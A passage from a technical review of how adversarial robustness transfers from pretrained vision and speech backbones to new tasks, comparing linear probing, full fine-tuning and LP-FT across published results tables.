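| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 83.05% / 0.00% | 72.05% / 17.70% | 45.84% |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 | 49.66% / 0.00% | 41.59% / 11.63% | 22.76% |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | 90.49% / 0.01% | 88.33% / 22.66% | 53.11% |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-100 | 72.84% / 0.05% | 68.88% / 15.21% | 29.54% |

The new classifiers clearly inherit some robustness, but how much depends on the comparison. The frozen backbone, whichever source it comes from, provides about 40% of the robustness that adversarial training on the target achieves on CIFAR-10, and about half on CIFAR-100. Comparing accuracy under attack before and after transfer makes the inherited share look larger. The robust CIFAR-100 network scores 22.76% on its own test images and 17.70% on CIFAR-10, but CIFAR-10 is much easier and has a tenth as many classes.

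The loss in clean accuracy varies more. A robust CIFAR-100 backbone lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 11 points, and the resulting model is both less accurate on clean images and less robust than the network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, which reaches 87.25% on clean images. The robust ImageNet backbone lowers clean accuracy by only two to four points, and Shafahi and colleagues report that the models built on it are considerably more accurate on clean images than those adversarially trained on the target. Both kinds of model received CIFAR images enlarged to 224×224, so the difference isn't due to resolution. Someone with a robust ImageNet backbone can therefore choose between transferring it for higher clean accuracy and adversarially training on the target for more robustness.

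### New classes from the same dataset

CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 differ in both the number of classes and the classes themselves. To separate the effects of these two differences, Shafahi and colleagues split CIFAR-100 at random into two sets of 50 classes and adversarially trained a network on one set. They froze its backbone and trained two new heads on clean images, one for the same 50 classes and one for the other 50.

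The head for the familiar classes reached 64.96% accuracy on clean images and 25.16% under PGD-20, while the head for the unfamiliar classes reached 58.48% and 15.86%. Changing the classes reduced clean accuracy by a tenth of its value and robust accuracy by more than a third, even though the number of classes and the kind of picture stayed the same. The features that identify a new class seem to be less robust than those the backbone used during adversarial training.

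Shafahi and colleagues also averaged the two heads' results, which gave 61.72% clean and 20.51% robust accuracy. They compared this with a network adversarially trained on all 100 classes (59.87% and 22.76%) and concluded that transfer matched adversarial training in accuracy. That conclusion is too generous, because each head chooses among 50 classes rather than 100, and one of them performs the same task its backbone was trained on.

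### When target images are scarce

To see how transfer does with little data, Shafahi and colleagues cut CIFAR-100 down to various numbers of images per class and compared three methods:

- adversarial training on the small dataset alone;
- fine-tuning the robust ImageNet model on adversarially perturbed target images;
- training a linear head on clean target images, with the robust ImageNet backbone frozen.

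With the fewest images per class, the clean-trained head had the highest accuracy both on clean images and under PGD-20. With more images, adversarial fine-tuning became more robust than the clean-trained head, but remained less accurate on clean images at every dataset size. Adversarial training without the ImageNet model did worse than adversarial fine-tuning on both measures. Results on smaller versions of CIFAR-10 were broadly similar.

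Overfitting is a plausible reason, since a large network can memorise a small set of perturbed images without becoming robust on new ones. But it isn't clear how much of the network the adversarial runs updated. The main text compares them to earlier work on adversarial fine-tuning, whereas the appendix gives settings for adversarial examples with a frozen feature extractor. If those runs trained only the head, the experiment compares clean and perturbed training images for the same small set of weights, and provides little evidence about adversarially fine-tuning a whole network.

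The speed advantage is easier to establish. Adversarial fine-tuning took about three times as long as training the clean head because every update required a three-step PGD attack, and the gap widens with more attack steps.

### Deeper heads and a false sign of robustness

The linear head on the robust ImageNet backbone reached only 88.84% accuracy on its CIFAR-100 training images. Shafahi and colleagues gave the head more capacity by adding hidden layers of 2,048 units each. One hidden layer raised training accuracy to 100%, but accuracy on new images did not improve, and adding more layers could lower it slightly.

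Robust accuracy under PGD-20 rose as they added layers, which would be good news except that it also rose on the ordinary backbone:

| Hidden layers in the head | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-20 accuracy, ordinary backbone | 0.00% | 0.03% | 0.09% | 0.31% | 6.61% |

Training a bigger head on clean data shouldn't make an ordinary backbone robust, so Shafahi and colleagues suspected that the attack was too weak. A head that fits its training data perfectly is prone to vanishing gradients, which weaken cross-entropy PGD. They switched to the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW), whose loss uses the class scores directly instead of first converting them to probabilities. With 20 steps, CW reduced the model's robust accuracy from 6.61% to 0.00%. Heads on the robust backbone stayed robust under CW even as they got deeper.

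A researcher who ran only PGD could easily have mistaken 6.61% for a small amount of real robustness. This is less of a concern for the linear heads, whose CW and PGD-20 scores differ by at most 3.4 points. PGD is the stronger attack for the move from ImageNet to CIFAR-10, where the score is 22.66% under PGD and 26.01% under CW. CW is stronger for the move from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, where the score is 9.68% under CW and 11.63% under PGD. The lower score is the better estimate in each case.

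The theorems about linear heads don't cover deeper ones, but in this experiment the hidden layers didn't magnify small changes in the representation enough to matter. Shafahi and colleagues also plotted the loss gradient, which shows the pixel changes that would raise the loss fastest. The plots contained recognisable features of the classes only with the robust backbone, not the ordinary one, whether or not the head had hidden layers. They therefore speculated that a robust backbone filters out irrelevant parts of the image before they reach the head.

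A related measurement problem arises with classifiers built on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps. Such a classifier may add random noise to its input, and a perturbation tuned to one sample of noise may then fail against the next. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) describes a 2025 result by Yagoda and colleagues, in which a head on frozen diffusion features was only slightly less robust than adversarially trained models. The 2026 paper tested a linear head on a CIFAR-10 diffusion model with the noise held fixed, and concluded that diffusion features still need robust training to be competitive.

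### Encoders made robust without labels

Self-supervised pretraining produces a backbone, often called an encoder, from unlabelled images. Contrastive learning, the most common form in this literature, trains the encoder on altered copies of each image, and adding adversarial perturbations to these copies can make the encoder robust. An encoder doesn't predict classes, so researchers must add a classifier before they can measure its robust accuracy.

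*Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Asymmetric InfoNCE* (2022) uses three tests that had become standard: a linear head trained on clean images, a linear head trained on perturbed images, and adversarial fine-tuning of the whole network. Only the clean-trained head isolates inherited robustness. This test is also demanding because attacks target the contrastive loss during pretraining but the classifier's loss during use. As *Task-Agnostic Robust Representation Learning* (2022) pointed out, an encoder that resists the first kind of attack need not resist the second.

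In *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021) aimed to get a robust classifier by training only the head, on clean images. Unlike the usual method, their pretraining method, AdvCL, perturbs the whole original image, as a real attacker would, rather than a cropped and recoloured copy. It also adds the image's fine detail as an extra view and trains the encoder to predict artificial labels made by clustering similar images.

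Perturbing the original images instead of the copies mattered most, raising accuracy under PGD-20 from 43.51% to 50.19% in a test with clean-trained heads on CIFAR-10. In a separate comparison, the cluster labels added about 1.6 points.

To test transfer across datasets, Fan and colleagues pretrained ResNet-18 encoders on CIFAR-10 and adapted them to STL-10, a photograph dataset that shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. RoCL and ACL are earlier adversarial contrastive methods, and the supervised encoder comes from ordinary adversarial training with labels. The perturbation budget is 8/255.

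| Pretraining | Clean-trained head: clean / PGD-20 / AutoAttack | Adversarial full fine-tuning: clean / PGD-20 / AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 54.70% / 30.45% / 22.26% | 62.78% / 36.7% / 33.10% |
| RoCL | 54.56% / 28.18% / 18.65% | 61.75% / 34.65% / 29.40% |
| ACL | 55.81% / 31.80% / 25.29% | 62.65% / 35.93% / 32.50% |
| AdvCL | 63.73% / 35.80% / 25.74% | 63.52% / 37.78% / 34.70% |

The clean-trained head on AdvCL comes within two points of adversarial full fine-tuning under PGD-20 but trails it by nine under AutoAttack. All four clean-trained heads lose between six and ten points when AutoAttack replaces PGD, whereas the adversarially fine-tuned models lose five at most. Using only PGD here would therefore overstate how much robustness the heads inherit from the encoders. Under AutoAttack, a clean-trained head reaches between 63% and 78% of the robustness that adversarial full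 fine-tuning achieves.

Every method was less robust on STL-10 when pretrained on CIFAR-100. AdvCL's clean-trained head, for example, scored 20.86% under AutoAttack, compared with 30.51% for adversarial full fine-tuning.

Fan and colleagues also trained heads on perturbed images while keeping the encoders frozen. On CIFAR-10, this raised PGD-20 accuracy by only 1.6 to 3.6 points over clean-trained heads. So the fragile weights that a head learns from clean training reduce robustness, but only slightly when the encoder was pretrained on the target images.

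### When a stable representation isn't enough

Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, found that some encoders that seemed robust were vulnerable to attacks on the classifier on top. They started with DINO, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet without labels, and fine-tuned it on ImageNet using DeACL, which keeps the representations of clean images close to the original ones and pulls the representations of perturbed images towards those of the clean images.

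They then trained linear heads on clean images and attacked the models in two ways, each with 20 steps at 8/255. One attack moved the representation as far as possible, much like the search behind the sensitivity score. The other was ordinary PGD on the classifier's loss.

| Target dataset | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack on the representation | Accuracy under PGD on the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
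| CIFAR-10 | 91% | 73% | 2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72% | 55% | 3% |
| STL-10 | 97% | 83% | 23% |

DeACL trains the encoder against perturbations chosen for how far they move the representation. PGD on the classifier can find a perturbation that moves the representation less but still crosses a decision boundary, so a good score against the first kind is weak evidence of robustness to PGD. Linear heads for segmentation, which classifies every pixel, also kept almost no accuracy under an attack designed for that task.

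Kowalczuk and colleagues blame the mismatch between datasets. Earlier work found that DeACL worked well, but it used CIFAR-10 for pretraining, robust tuning and testing. STL-10's images come from ImageNet, which would explain why results are best on that dataset. The perturbation budget may also contribute, since 8/255 is more than the robust ImageNet network of Shafahi and colleagues could withstand even on its own task.

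In *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (October 2026) got much better results with the same basic design. They tuned speech encoders on unlabelled recordings so that small changes to the sound would barely change the representation at any layer, then froze the encoders and trained linear heads on clean recordings for four tasks: recognising keywords and a speaker's intent, identity and emotion. The attacker could add noise 30 decibels quieter than the recording, and an answer counted as robust only if it survived four attacks, each with access to the head.

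These are averages over the four tasks for one encoder, Wav2Vec2:

| Encoder and head | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original encoder, clean-trained head | 86.1% | 2.4% |
| Robust encoder, clean-trained head | 84.0% | 46.1% |
| Robust encoder, clean-trained head with wider margins | 82.9% | 50.4% |
| Robust encoder, adversarially trained head | 80.9% | 53.1% |
| Original encoder, adversarial training of all weights on each task | 81.6% | 63.0% |

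The clean-trained head gets almost three quarters of the robustness of full adversarial training and is slightly more accurate on clean recordings. Training the head to widen its margins added about four points of robust accuracy without using any adversarial examples. The margin is the distance from a representation to the nearest decision boundary, which is the threshold in the second theorem of Nern and colleagues.

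Robustness also depends on which layers the head reads. In this setup, it reads a weighted mixture of all the encoder's layers. When Mousavi and colleagues stabilised only the last layer, robust accuracy on Wav2Vec2 rose by an average of 22.6 points, compared with 43.8 when they stabilised all of them.

Full adversarial training gives the most robustness on its own task, but the resulting backbone may be hard to reuse. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026) compares full adversarial training with label-free robust tuning of a tokenizer, a network that turns an image into a sequence of codes. Adversarially fine-tuning the tokenizer and classifier together gave the best clean and robust accuracy on the training task, a small subset of ImageNet. The same tokenizer severely reduced clean performance when used in a different model on different tasks. The label-free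 version improved robustness on other datasets too.

### One tuning for many tasks

A defence that works for every later task would have to survive clean downstream training. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* tests this. Its method, ZePAD, combines two adversarially fine-tuned encoders with a third trained only on clean images. It freezes all three, trains a three-layer head on each with clean target images, and weights the heads' predictions by confidence.

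Encoders adversarially tuned on CIFAR-10 and given new heads for STL-10 averaged 73.19% accuracy under attack, compared with 52.03% for the original encoders. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the averages were 59.47% and 13.11%, respectively.

These figures aren't comparable with PGD or AutoAttack scores, even though the budget is larger at 10/255, because the attacker crafts perturbations on a public encoder without using the target task's heads. This is true even in the paper's "white-box" test, where the attacker knows both public encoders. Such attacks are a realistic threat, but they are much weaker than attacks that follow gradients through the complete classifier.

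In an ablation on Animals-10, a set of animal photographs, a single original encoder scored 35.46% under attack. Combining three encoders without adversarial tuning raised this to 59.40%, and adding the tuning raised it to 74.71%. So about 24 of the 39 points gained came from combining encoders, probably because perturbations made for one encoder work less well on the others. An attacker with access to the whole model would probably undo much of that gain.

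### The missing comparison with clean full fine-tuning

Training a new head on clean images over a frozen backbone can show that a classifier inherits robustness, but testing whether freezing is the best way to preserve it requires adapting the same backbone in other ways on the same images. Shafahi and colleagues found a better compromise than freezing by updating all the weights with a penalty on changes to the representation. They could also retrain the last few blocks of a robust network on clean images from its original training dataset without losing robustness.

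Fan and colleagues left clean full fine-tuning out of their experiments because they believe a model can't preserve robustness when clean training updates all its weights. They cite *Adversarial Robustness* (2020), in which Chen, Liu and colleagues adversarially pretrained the first three blocks of a ResNet on tasks that need no labels: predicting how far an image was rotated, putting shuffled patches in order, or finding the patch that belonged in a gap. They then trained the network to classify CIFAR-10, the same dataset they had used for pretraining, and tested it against PGD-20 at about 8/255.

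| Pretraining puzzle | Clean training, first three blocks frozen: clean / PGD-20 | Clean training of all blocks: clean / PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 86.83% / 18.22% | 94.79% / 0.00% |
| Missing patches | 78.93% / 6.30% | 94.69% / 0.00% |
| Shuffled patches | 80.47% / 2.68% | 93.06% / 0.00% |

The zeros are strong evidence that clean full fine-tuning can destroy robustness, but not that it always does. The later blocks started from random weights, so large early errors could flow back into the pretrained ones. Training also lasted up to 100 passes over the data and began at a learning rate of 0.1, 100 times the rate Shafahi and colleagues used to retrain blocks of their robust CIFAR networks. A gentler procedure on a fully pretrained backbone might have preserved more robustness.

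The frozen runs trained every block above the third on clean data, so they are also not linear probing. Adversarially training those blocks instead raised robust accuracy to between 32.59% and 45.10%, so most of the loss of robustness in the frozen runs came from the newly trained layers rather than the pretrained ones.

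## Linear probing and full fine-tuning compared directly

In 2023, Nern and colleagues compared linear probing, full fine-tuning and LP-FT on fully pretrained backbones. They used each method to adapt the robust CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks from their tests of the two theorems to the same clean images. With the CIFAR-100 backbone, linear probing kept far more robustness than the other two methods. With the ImageNet backbone, it did much worse than both on two of the three datasets and about equally well on the third.

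### Opposite results from two backbones

The CIFAR-100 backbone takes 32×32 images, and its models were tested with PGD-20 at 8/255, the budget used in its adversarial training. Full fine-tuning and linear probing each ran for 20 passes over the data, and the second stage of LP-FT ran for 10. The ratio below is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy. The sensitivity score is for the backbone after adaptation. Linear probing doesn't change the backbone, so its rows also show the score before transfer.

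| Target | Method | Clean | Robust (8/255) | Ratio | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Linear probing | 70.9% | 42.2% | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | Full fine-tuning | 94.2% | 3.9% | 0.04 | 8.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | LP-FT | 93.9% | 1.4% | 0.01 | 6.44 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Linear probing | 84% | 56.2% | 0.67 | 2.11 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Full fine-tuning | 95.1% | 40% | 0.42 | 6.68 |
| Fashion-MNIST | LP-FT | 95% | 36% | 0.38 | 4.27 |
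| Intel Image | Linear probing | 78.5% | 56.8% | 0.72 | 1.05 |
| Intel Image | Full fine-tuning | 90.1% | 7.5% | 0.08 | 6.86 |
| Intel Image | LP-FT | 89.2% | 27.1% | 0.30 | 3.02 |

On CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning yields 23 points more clean accuracy than linear probing but 38 points less robust accuracy. PGD causes the linear-probed model to misclassify 40% of the images it had classified correctly, compared with 96% for the fully fine-tuned model. Robustness falls nearly the same way on Intel Image, but not on Fashion-MNIST, where the fully fine-tuned model still classifies 40% of the images correctly under attack, a high share for a budget of 8/255.

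Training the head before fine-tuning the whole model (LP-FT) helped on Intel Image, where it kept 27.1%, compared with 7.5% for plain full fine-tuning. On the other two datasets, LP-FT was slightly less robust than plain full fine-tuning.

The ImageNet backbone takes 256×256 images, and its models were tested against PGD-20 with a perturbation budget of only 1/255. For this backbone, linear probing and full fine-tuning each ran for 10 epochs, and the second stage of LP-FT ran for 5.

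| Target | Method | Clean | Robust (1/255) | Ratio | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Linear probing | 92.4% | 15.8% | 0.17 | 15.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Full fine-tuning | 98.6% | 38.4% | 0.39 | 12.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | LP-FT | 98.5% | 44.5% | 0.45 | 9.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Linear probing | 87.2% | 0% | 0 | 53.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Full fine-tuning | 95.7% | 63.5% | 0.66 | 9.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | LP-FT | 95.6% | 73.9% | 0.77 | 5.1 |
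| Intel Image | Linear probing | 91.2% | 85.3% | 0.94 | 2.7 |
| Intel Image | Full fine-tuning | 93.9% | 85.8% | 0.91 | 3.8 |
| Intel Image | LP-FT | 93.9% | 85.9% | 0.91 | 3.9 |

With this backbone, full fine-tuning beats linear probing on both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, so there is no trade-off between the two. LP-FT adds another 6 to 10 points of robust accuracy with almost no loss of clean accuracy. On Intel Image, the three methods are within 0.6 points of each other in robust accuracy. Linear probing has a slightly higher ratio of robust to clean accuracy there, but only because its clean accuracy is lower.

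The pretrained head may not be the reason LP-FT outperforms full fine-tuning. LP-FT also updated the backbone for half as long, and a full fine-tuning run of 5 passes might have done equally well.

Both tables use only one attack, PGD-20, with a coarse fixed step of 0.7 times the perturbation budget. The robust accuracies of the fine-tuned models are probably less reliable than those of the linear probes, because PGD has trouble with very confident models. Only a very large error would close the gap on Fashion-MNIST, where linear probing has zero robust accuracy.

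### What linear probing costs in clean accuracy

Linear probing had the lowest clean accuracy in all six pairings, by 3 to 23 points. In 2020, Salman and colleagues measured this gap on a larger set of twelve tasks, adapting ordinary and adversarially trained ImageNet networks both by training only a new head and by training the whole network. They did not attack the adapted models, so their results cover only clean accuracy.

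| Target | Robust backbone, linear probing | Robust backbone, full fine-tuning | Ordinary backbone, linear probing | Ordinary backbone, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft models | 44.24% | 86.26% | 38.52% | 86.19% |
| Car models | 51.35% | 91.37% | 44.54% | 91.37% |
| Bird species | 50.75% | 76.41% | 48.40% | 75.90% |
| Dishes | 69.32% | 89.10% | 65.73% | 88.61% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.16% | 89.22% | 60.08% | 86.20% |
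| Textures | 70.38% | 77.05% | 70.32% | 76.11% |
| Scenes | 58.80% | 64.97% | 56.02% | 63.90% |
| Flowers | 92.05% | 96.94% | 91.83% | 97.13% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.50% | 98.70% | 81.29% | 97.72% |
| Caltech-101 | 92.54% | 95.67% | 90.01% | 94.85% |
| Caltech-256 | 85.16% | 87.92% | 82.87% | 86.54% |
| Cat and dog breeds | 92.08% | 94.36% | 91.92% | 94.43% |

With a robust backbone, full fine-tuning adds 2 points of accuracy for pet breeds and 42 for aircraft. The largest gains come on tasks whose classes differ in details that a network probably doesn't learn from ImageNet. Pet breeds also differ in fine detail, but ImageNet already contains many dog breeds. Classifying crop diseases could easily be one of the tasks with large gains, in which case a frozen backbone would give a model too inaccurate to use, however robust it is.

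The robust backbones match or beat the ordinary ones almost everywhere. This is the main finding of Salman and colleagues, and it is surprising because adversarial training lowers accuracy on ImageNet itself. But they chose the best architecture and robustness level for each dataset. On most datasets other than CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the best level was about ten times lower than on those two, so many of the robust networks in the table were trained only against very small perturbations.

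Starting from a backbone robust enough to be worth preserving can reduce accuracy more. On pet breeds, the most robust ResNet-50 reached 76.69% with linear probing, against 90.92% for the ordinary ResNet-50. With full fine-tuning, the figures were 88.13% and 93.49%. Full fine-tuning thus narrowed the gap from 14 points to 5, but freezing the backbone to keep its robustness means accepting the larger gap.

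### How sensitivity changes during fine-tuning

In the experiments of Nern and colleagues, full fine-tuning raised low sensitivity scores and lowered high ones. With the CIFAR-100 backbone, the score rose on every dataset, by a factor of 3 to 9. With the ImageNet backbone, it fell from 15.7 to 12.6 on CIFAR-10 and from 53.2 to 9.0 on Fashion-MNIST, and rose only from 2.7 to 3.8 on Intel Image.

Robust accuracy moved in the opposite direction to the score in five of the six pairings. In the sixth, Intel Image on the ImageNet backbone, neither changed much. This fits the idea that a classifier is about as robust as its representation is stable. It also helps explain the ImageNet results on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, where the frozen backbone had little stability to preserve. Nern and colleagues suggest that a high score before transfer may indicate when fine-tuning will keep more robustness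 than linear probing, but this hypothesis rests on two cases with the same backbone and still needs testing.

The score is less good at ranking full fine-tuning against LP-FT. On CIFAR-10 with the CIFAR-100 backbone, LP-FT has the lower score (6.44 against 8.93) and also the lower robust accuracy. The head accounts for part of this. Theorem 1 multiplies the score by the length of the head's longest row, and LP-FT starts its second stage with the long rows that linear probing produced:

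| CIFAR-100 backbone, CIFAR-10 target | Sensitivity | Longest row of head | Product | Measured rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 0.98 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 0.73 |
| Full fine-tuning | 8.93 | 1.31 | 11.7 | 8.7 |
| LP-FT | 6.44 | 4.42 | 28.5 | 14.1 |

The product orders the three methods correctly by loss, but it can't fully explain their robust accuracies, because longer rows also widen the gaps between class scores that an attacker has to close. The order doesn't hold on Intel Image with the same backbone, where LP-FT has a higher product than full fine-tuning (9.3 against 7.5) but its loss rises less and it is much more robust.

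Loss and accuracy can also rank the two methods differently. On CIFAR-10 with the ImageNet backbone, an attack raises the loss by 4.39 after full fine-tuning and by 4.14 after linear probing, though the fine-tuned model classifies more than twice as many attacked images correctly. Its larger increase in loss presumably comes from wrong predictions made with high confidence.

The bound in Theorem 1 holds for all twelve models with retrained backbones. It is too large by a factor of about 3 to 23 for these models, compared with 12 to 55 for the linear-probed ones. The bound is tightest for fine-tuned models whose loss rises steeply under attack, which are closer to the confidently wrong model assumed in the theorem's constant.

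### Enlarged images

Fine-tuning beats linear probing on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, the two datasets whose images need the most enlargement for the ImageNet backbone. The methods tie on Intel Image, whose 150×150 photographs need much less enlargement. Fine-tuning can adjust the backbone's filters to the blocky enlarged images, whereas linear probing keeps the filters learned on sharp photographs.

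Salman and colleagues have evidence that enlargement matters this much, at least for clean accuracy. They shrank every dataset to 32×32 and enlarged it again before adaptation. On Caltech-101, a set of object photographs, this had very different effects on three versions of a ResNet-50:

| Backbone and method | Original images | Shrunk and enlarged | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, linear probing | 88.95% | 56.55% | 32 points |
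| Ordinary, full fine-tuning | 93.42% | 82.18% | 11 points |
| Robust (ε = 3), linear probing | 87.43% | 78.86% | 9 points |

Shrinking an image removes detail, so some loss is unavoidable. But the ordinary network loses three times as much when frozen as when fully fine-tuned, so training the backbone on enlarged images does improve its performance on them. The robust backbone performs fairly well on them even when frozen, which also explains its 14-point lead on CIFAR-10 in the table of twelve tasks.

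If enlarging the images causes the reversal, enlarging them less should remove it. Nern and colleagues measured 57% robust accuracy after linear probing on CIFAR-10 at 128×128, well above the 38.4% for full fine-tuning and the 44.5% for LP-FT at 256×256.

This evidence is nearly conclusive, but the experiments did not include full fine-tuning at the smaller sizes. An attacker at 128×128 has only a quarter as many pixels to change as at full size, so the fine-tuned models might also have been more robust there. Someone adapting a robust ImageNet backbone to tiny images could try enlarging them less before giving up on a frozen backbone. Clean accuracy would suffer, since the linear-probed model reached 86% at 128×128, compared with 98.6% for full fine-tuning at full size.

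### The missing ordinary backbone

Nern and colleagues fine-tuned only robust backbones, so the comparison has no control. This hardly matters for the linear-probed models at 8/255, where frozen ordinary backbones score close to zero, but it matters a great deal for the fine-tuned models at 1/255.

On Fashion-MNIST, the adversarially pretrained ImageNet backbone had 0% robust accuracy when frozen and 63.5% after full fine-tuning on clean images. Fine-tuning can't have preserved robustness that the frozen model didn't show on these images. Adversarial pretraining may have given fine-tuning a better starting point, or any well-trained ImageNet network might have reached similar robust accuracy. Distinguishing these explanations would require the same fine-tuning run on an ImageNet backbone without adversarial pretraining.

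The nearest substitute is *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* by Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025). They used eight ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet, one with labels and seven without. None had been adversarially trained. They adapted the networks by linear probing and by full fine-tuning, then attacked them with the single-step FGSM.

| Ordinary backbone, CIFAR-10 target | Linear probing, clean / FGSM | Full fine-tuning, clean / FGSM |
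|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 91.4% / 42.8% | 96.2% / 62.3% |
| SimCLR | 91.0% / 37.9% | 97.2% / 67.3% |
| MoCoV3 | 94.7% / 33.0% | 96.9% / 72.0% |
| SwAV | 93.9% / 19.4% | 96.8% / 79.9% |

Full fine-tuning scored higher under attack than linear probing for all eight networks, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. So the pattern that Nern and colleagues found on their ImageNet backbone can arise without robust pretraining. These results don't show how much of their 38.4% or 63.5% would arise without it, because FGSM is much weaker than PGD-20 and subtracting one set of percentages from the other would be meaningless.

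The result extends beyond FGSM. In Çağatan and colleagues' experiments, linear-probed models lost 60% of their accuracy to attacks that tailor a perturbation to each image, and fine-tuned models lost 49%, averaged over the target datasets. A network's vulnerability on ImageNet had a rank correlation of 0.79 with its vulnerability to these attacks after linear probing, but only 0.12 after full fine-tuning. The sensitivity score is also a poor predictor after full fine-tuning.

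Full fine-tuning also did better with an ordinary vision transformer under a stronger attack, PGD-15 at 1/255. Li and colleagues found that it balanced accuracy and robustness better than linear probing on all five of their datasets. On CIFAR-10, the area under the curve was 0.11 for full fine-tuning and 0.06 for linear probing, though these areas don't show which finished model was more robust.

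*Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, by John and Behmanush, adds little to this comparison. They fine-tuned three ordinary ImageNet networks but included no linear probing, and they report only the lowest and highest accuracy over attack budgets from 0.001 to 0.5. Their attacks also look too weak. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same flat grey, which would limit accuracy to 10% on CIFAR-10 because its ten classes are equally common. Yet the lowest accuracy they report for ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 under PGD is 23.20%.

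### Budget and source model

The attack budget might explain part of the reversal. At 1/255, all three Intel Image models built on the ImageNet backbone keep more than 90% of their correct answers, so the attack is too mild to separate the methods. A fine-tuned model might keep most of its correct answers at 1/255 but lose most of them at 8/255.

Checking this would require no new training, only attacks on the finished ImageNet models at larger budgets and on the finished CIFAR-100 models at 1/255. Nern and colleagues varied the budget for linear-probed CIFAR-100 models, but only upwards, to 16/255 and 24/255. It is unclear from their data whether the two backbones respond differently to fine-tuning or whether similar models appear different because they were attacked at different budgets.

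The ImageNet network is larger than the CIFAR-100 network, with about 66 million weights against 46 million, and was pretrained on a much larger and more varied set of photographs. Both networks started full fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.001. The ImageNet network was not fine-tuned more gently, because its smaller batches gave it about 15,600 updates on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, against about 7,800 for the CIFAR-100 network.

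A more promising difference is how well each frozen backbone already suits the task. This table puts the change in clean accuracy from linear probing to full fine-tuning next to the change in robust accuracy:

| Backbone and target | Change in clean accuracy | Change in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | +23.3 | −38.3 |
| CIFAR-100 to Intel Image | +11.6 | −49.3 |
| CIFAR-100 to Fashion-MNIST | +11.1 | −16.2 |
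| ImageNet to Fashion-MNIST | +8.5 | +63.5 |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | +6.2 | +22.6 |
| ImageNet to Intel Image | +2.7 | +0.5 |

Robust accuracy fell in the three pairings where fine-tuning had the most clean accuracy to gain, and rose or stayed level in the others. Perhaps a backbone that already separates the classes well needs to change less, and so loses less of its stability. However, the three falls are the three CIFAR-100 pairings, so this explanation can't be separated from the budget and the other differences between the backbones. Intel Image is the most informative dataset because enlargement plays little part in it. On that dataset, the loss in robust accuracy from full fine-tuning went from 49 points to zero, and either the budget or the backbone could be responsible.

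### Image corruptions instead of attacks

Yamada and Otani (2022), in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, reached a pessimistic conclusion about full fine-tuning from a different kind of test. They used four of Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50s, which had been adversarially trained with perturbations limited to a length of ε = 0.1, 1, 3 or 5. They fully fine-tuned each one to detect objects in COCO's everyday photographs and to label every pixel in ADE20K's scenes. Then they measured the percentage of performance that each model lost under 15 synthetic corruptions, such as noise, blur and snow. These corruptions aren't chosen to fool a particular model, so the results don't measure adversarial robustness.

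On ImageNet, the network with ε = 0.1 had the highest clean accuracy of the four and lost the least under corruption. After fine-tuning, it lost the most on both new tasks. Yamada and Otani concluded that adversarial pretraining doesn't help robustness transfer.

Their own result does not fit that conclusion well. The network with ε = 0.1 is the least adversarially robust of the four and is close to an ordinary one, with an ImageNet accuracy of 74.78%, against 75.80% without adversarial training. If it had the largest drop, then the three backbones with more adversarial training had smaller drops, which is some evidence that such training helps. The networks' ranking on corrupted ImageNet images is what failed to transfer.

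The evidence in favour of adversarial training is weak too, because the more robust backbones also did worse on clean images, and a percentage drop can make a weaker model look more robust. In another experiment in the same paper, Yamada and Otani fine-tuned a detector with and without PRIME, a method that corrupts the training images. PRIME reduced the drop on corrupted images from 22.29% to 21.21%, but the detector's score fell from 36.42 to 31.47 on clean images and from 28.30 to 24.80 on corrupted ones.

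They also tested networks pretrained on corrupted images instead of adversarial ones. With frozen backbones, an ordinary ResNet-50 lost 49% of its ADE20K performance under noise, while one pretrained with DeepAug+, a combination of augmentation methods, lost 20%. After full fine-tuning, the networks pretrained on corrupted images were still more robust than the ordinary ResNet-50 on detection and segmentation, but on CIFAR-10 the ordinary ResNet-50 was the most robust. As with adversarial robustness, how much corruption robustness survives full fine-tuning depends on the target task.

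An ordinary Swin transformer had the smallest drops on detection and segmentation after full fine-tuning. Yamada and Otani suggest that robustness due to a network's architecture is harder to lose, since weight updates don't alter the architecture. For robustness stored in the weights, lower learning rates led to smaller percentage drops under corruption, but also to worse performance on clean images within the same training time.

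## Vision transformers: inherited robustness separated from relearned robustness

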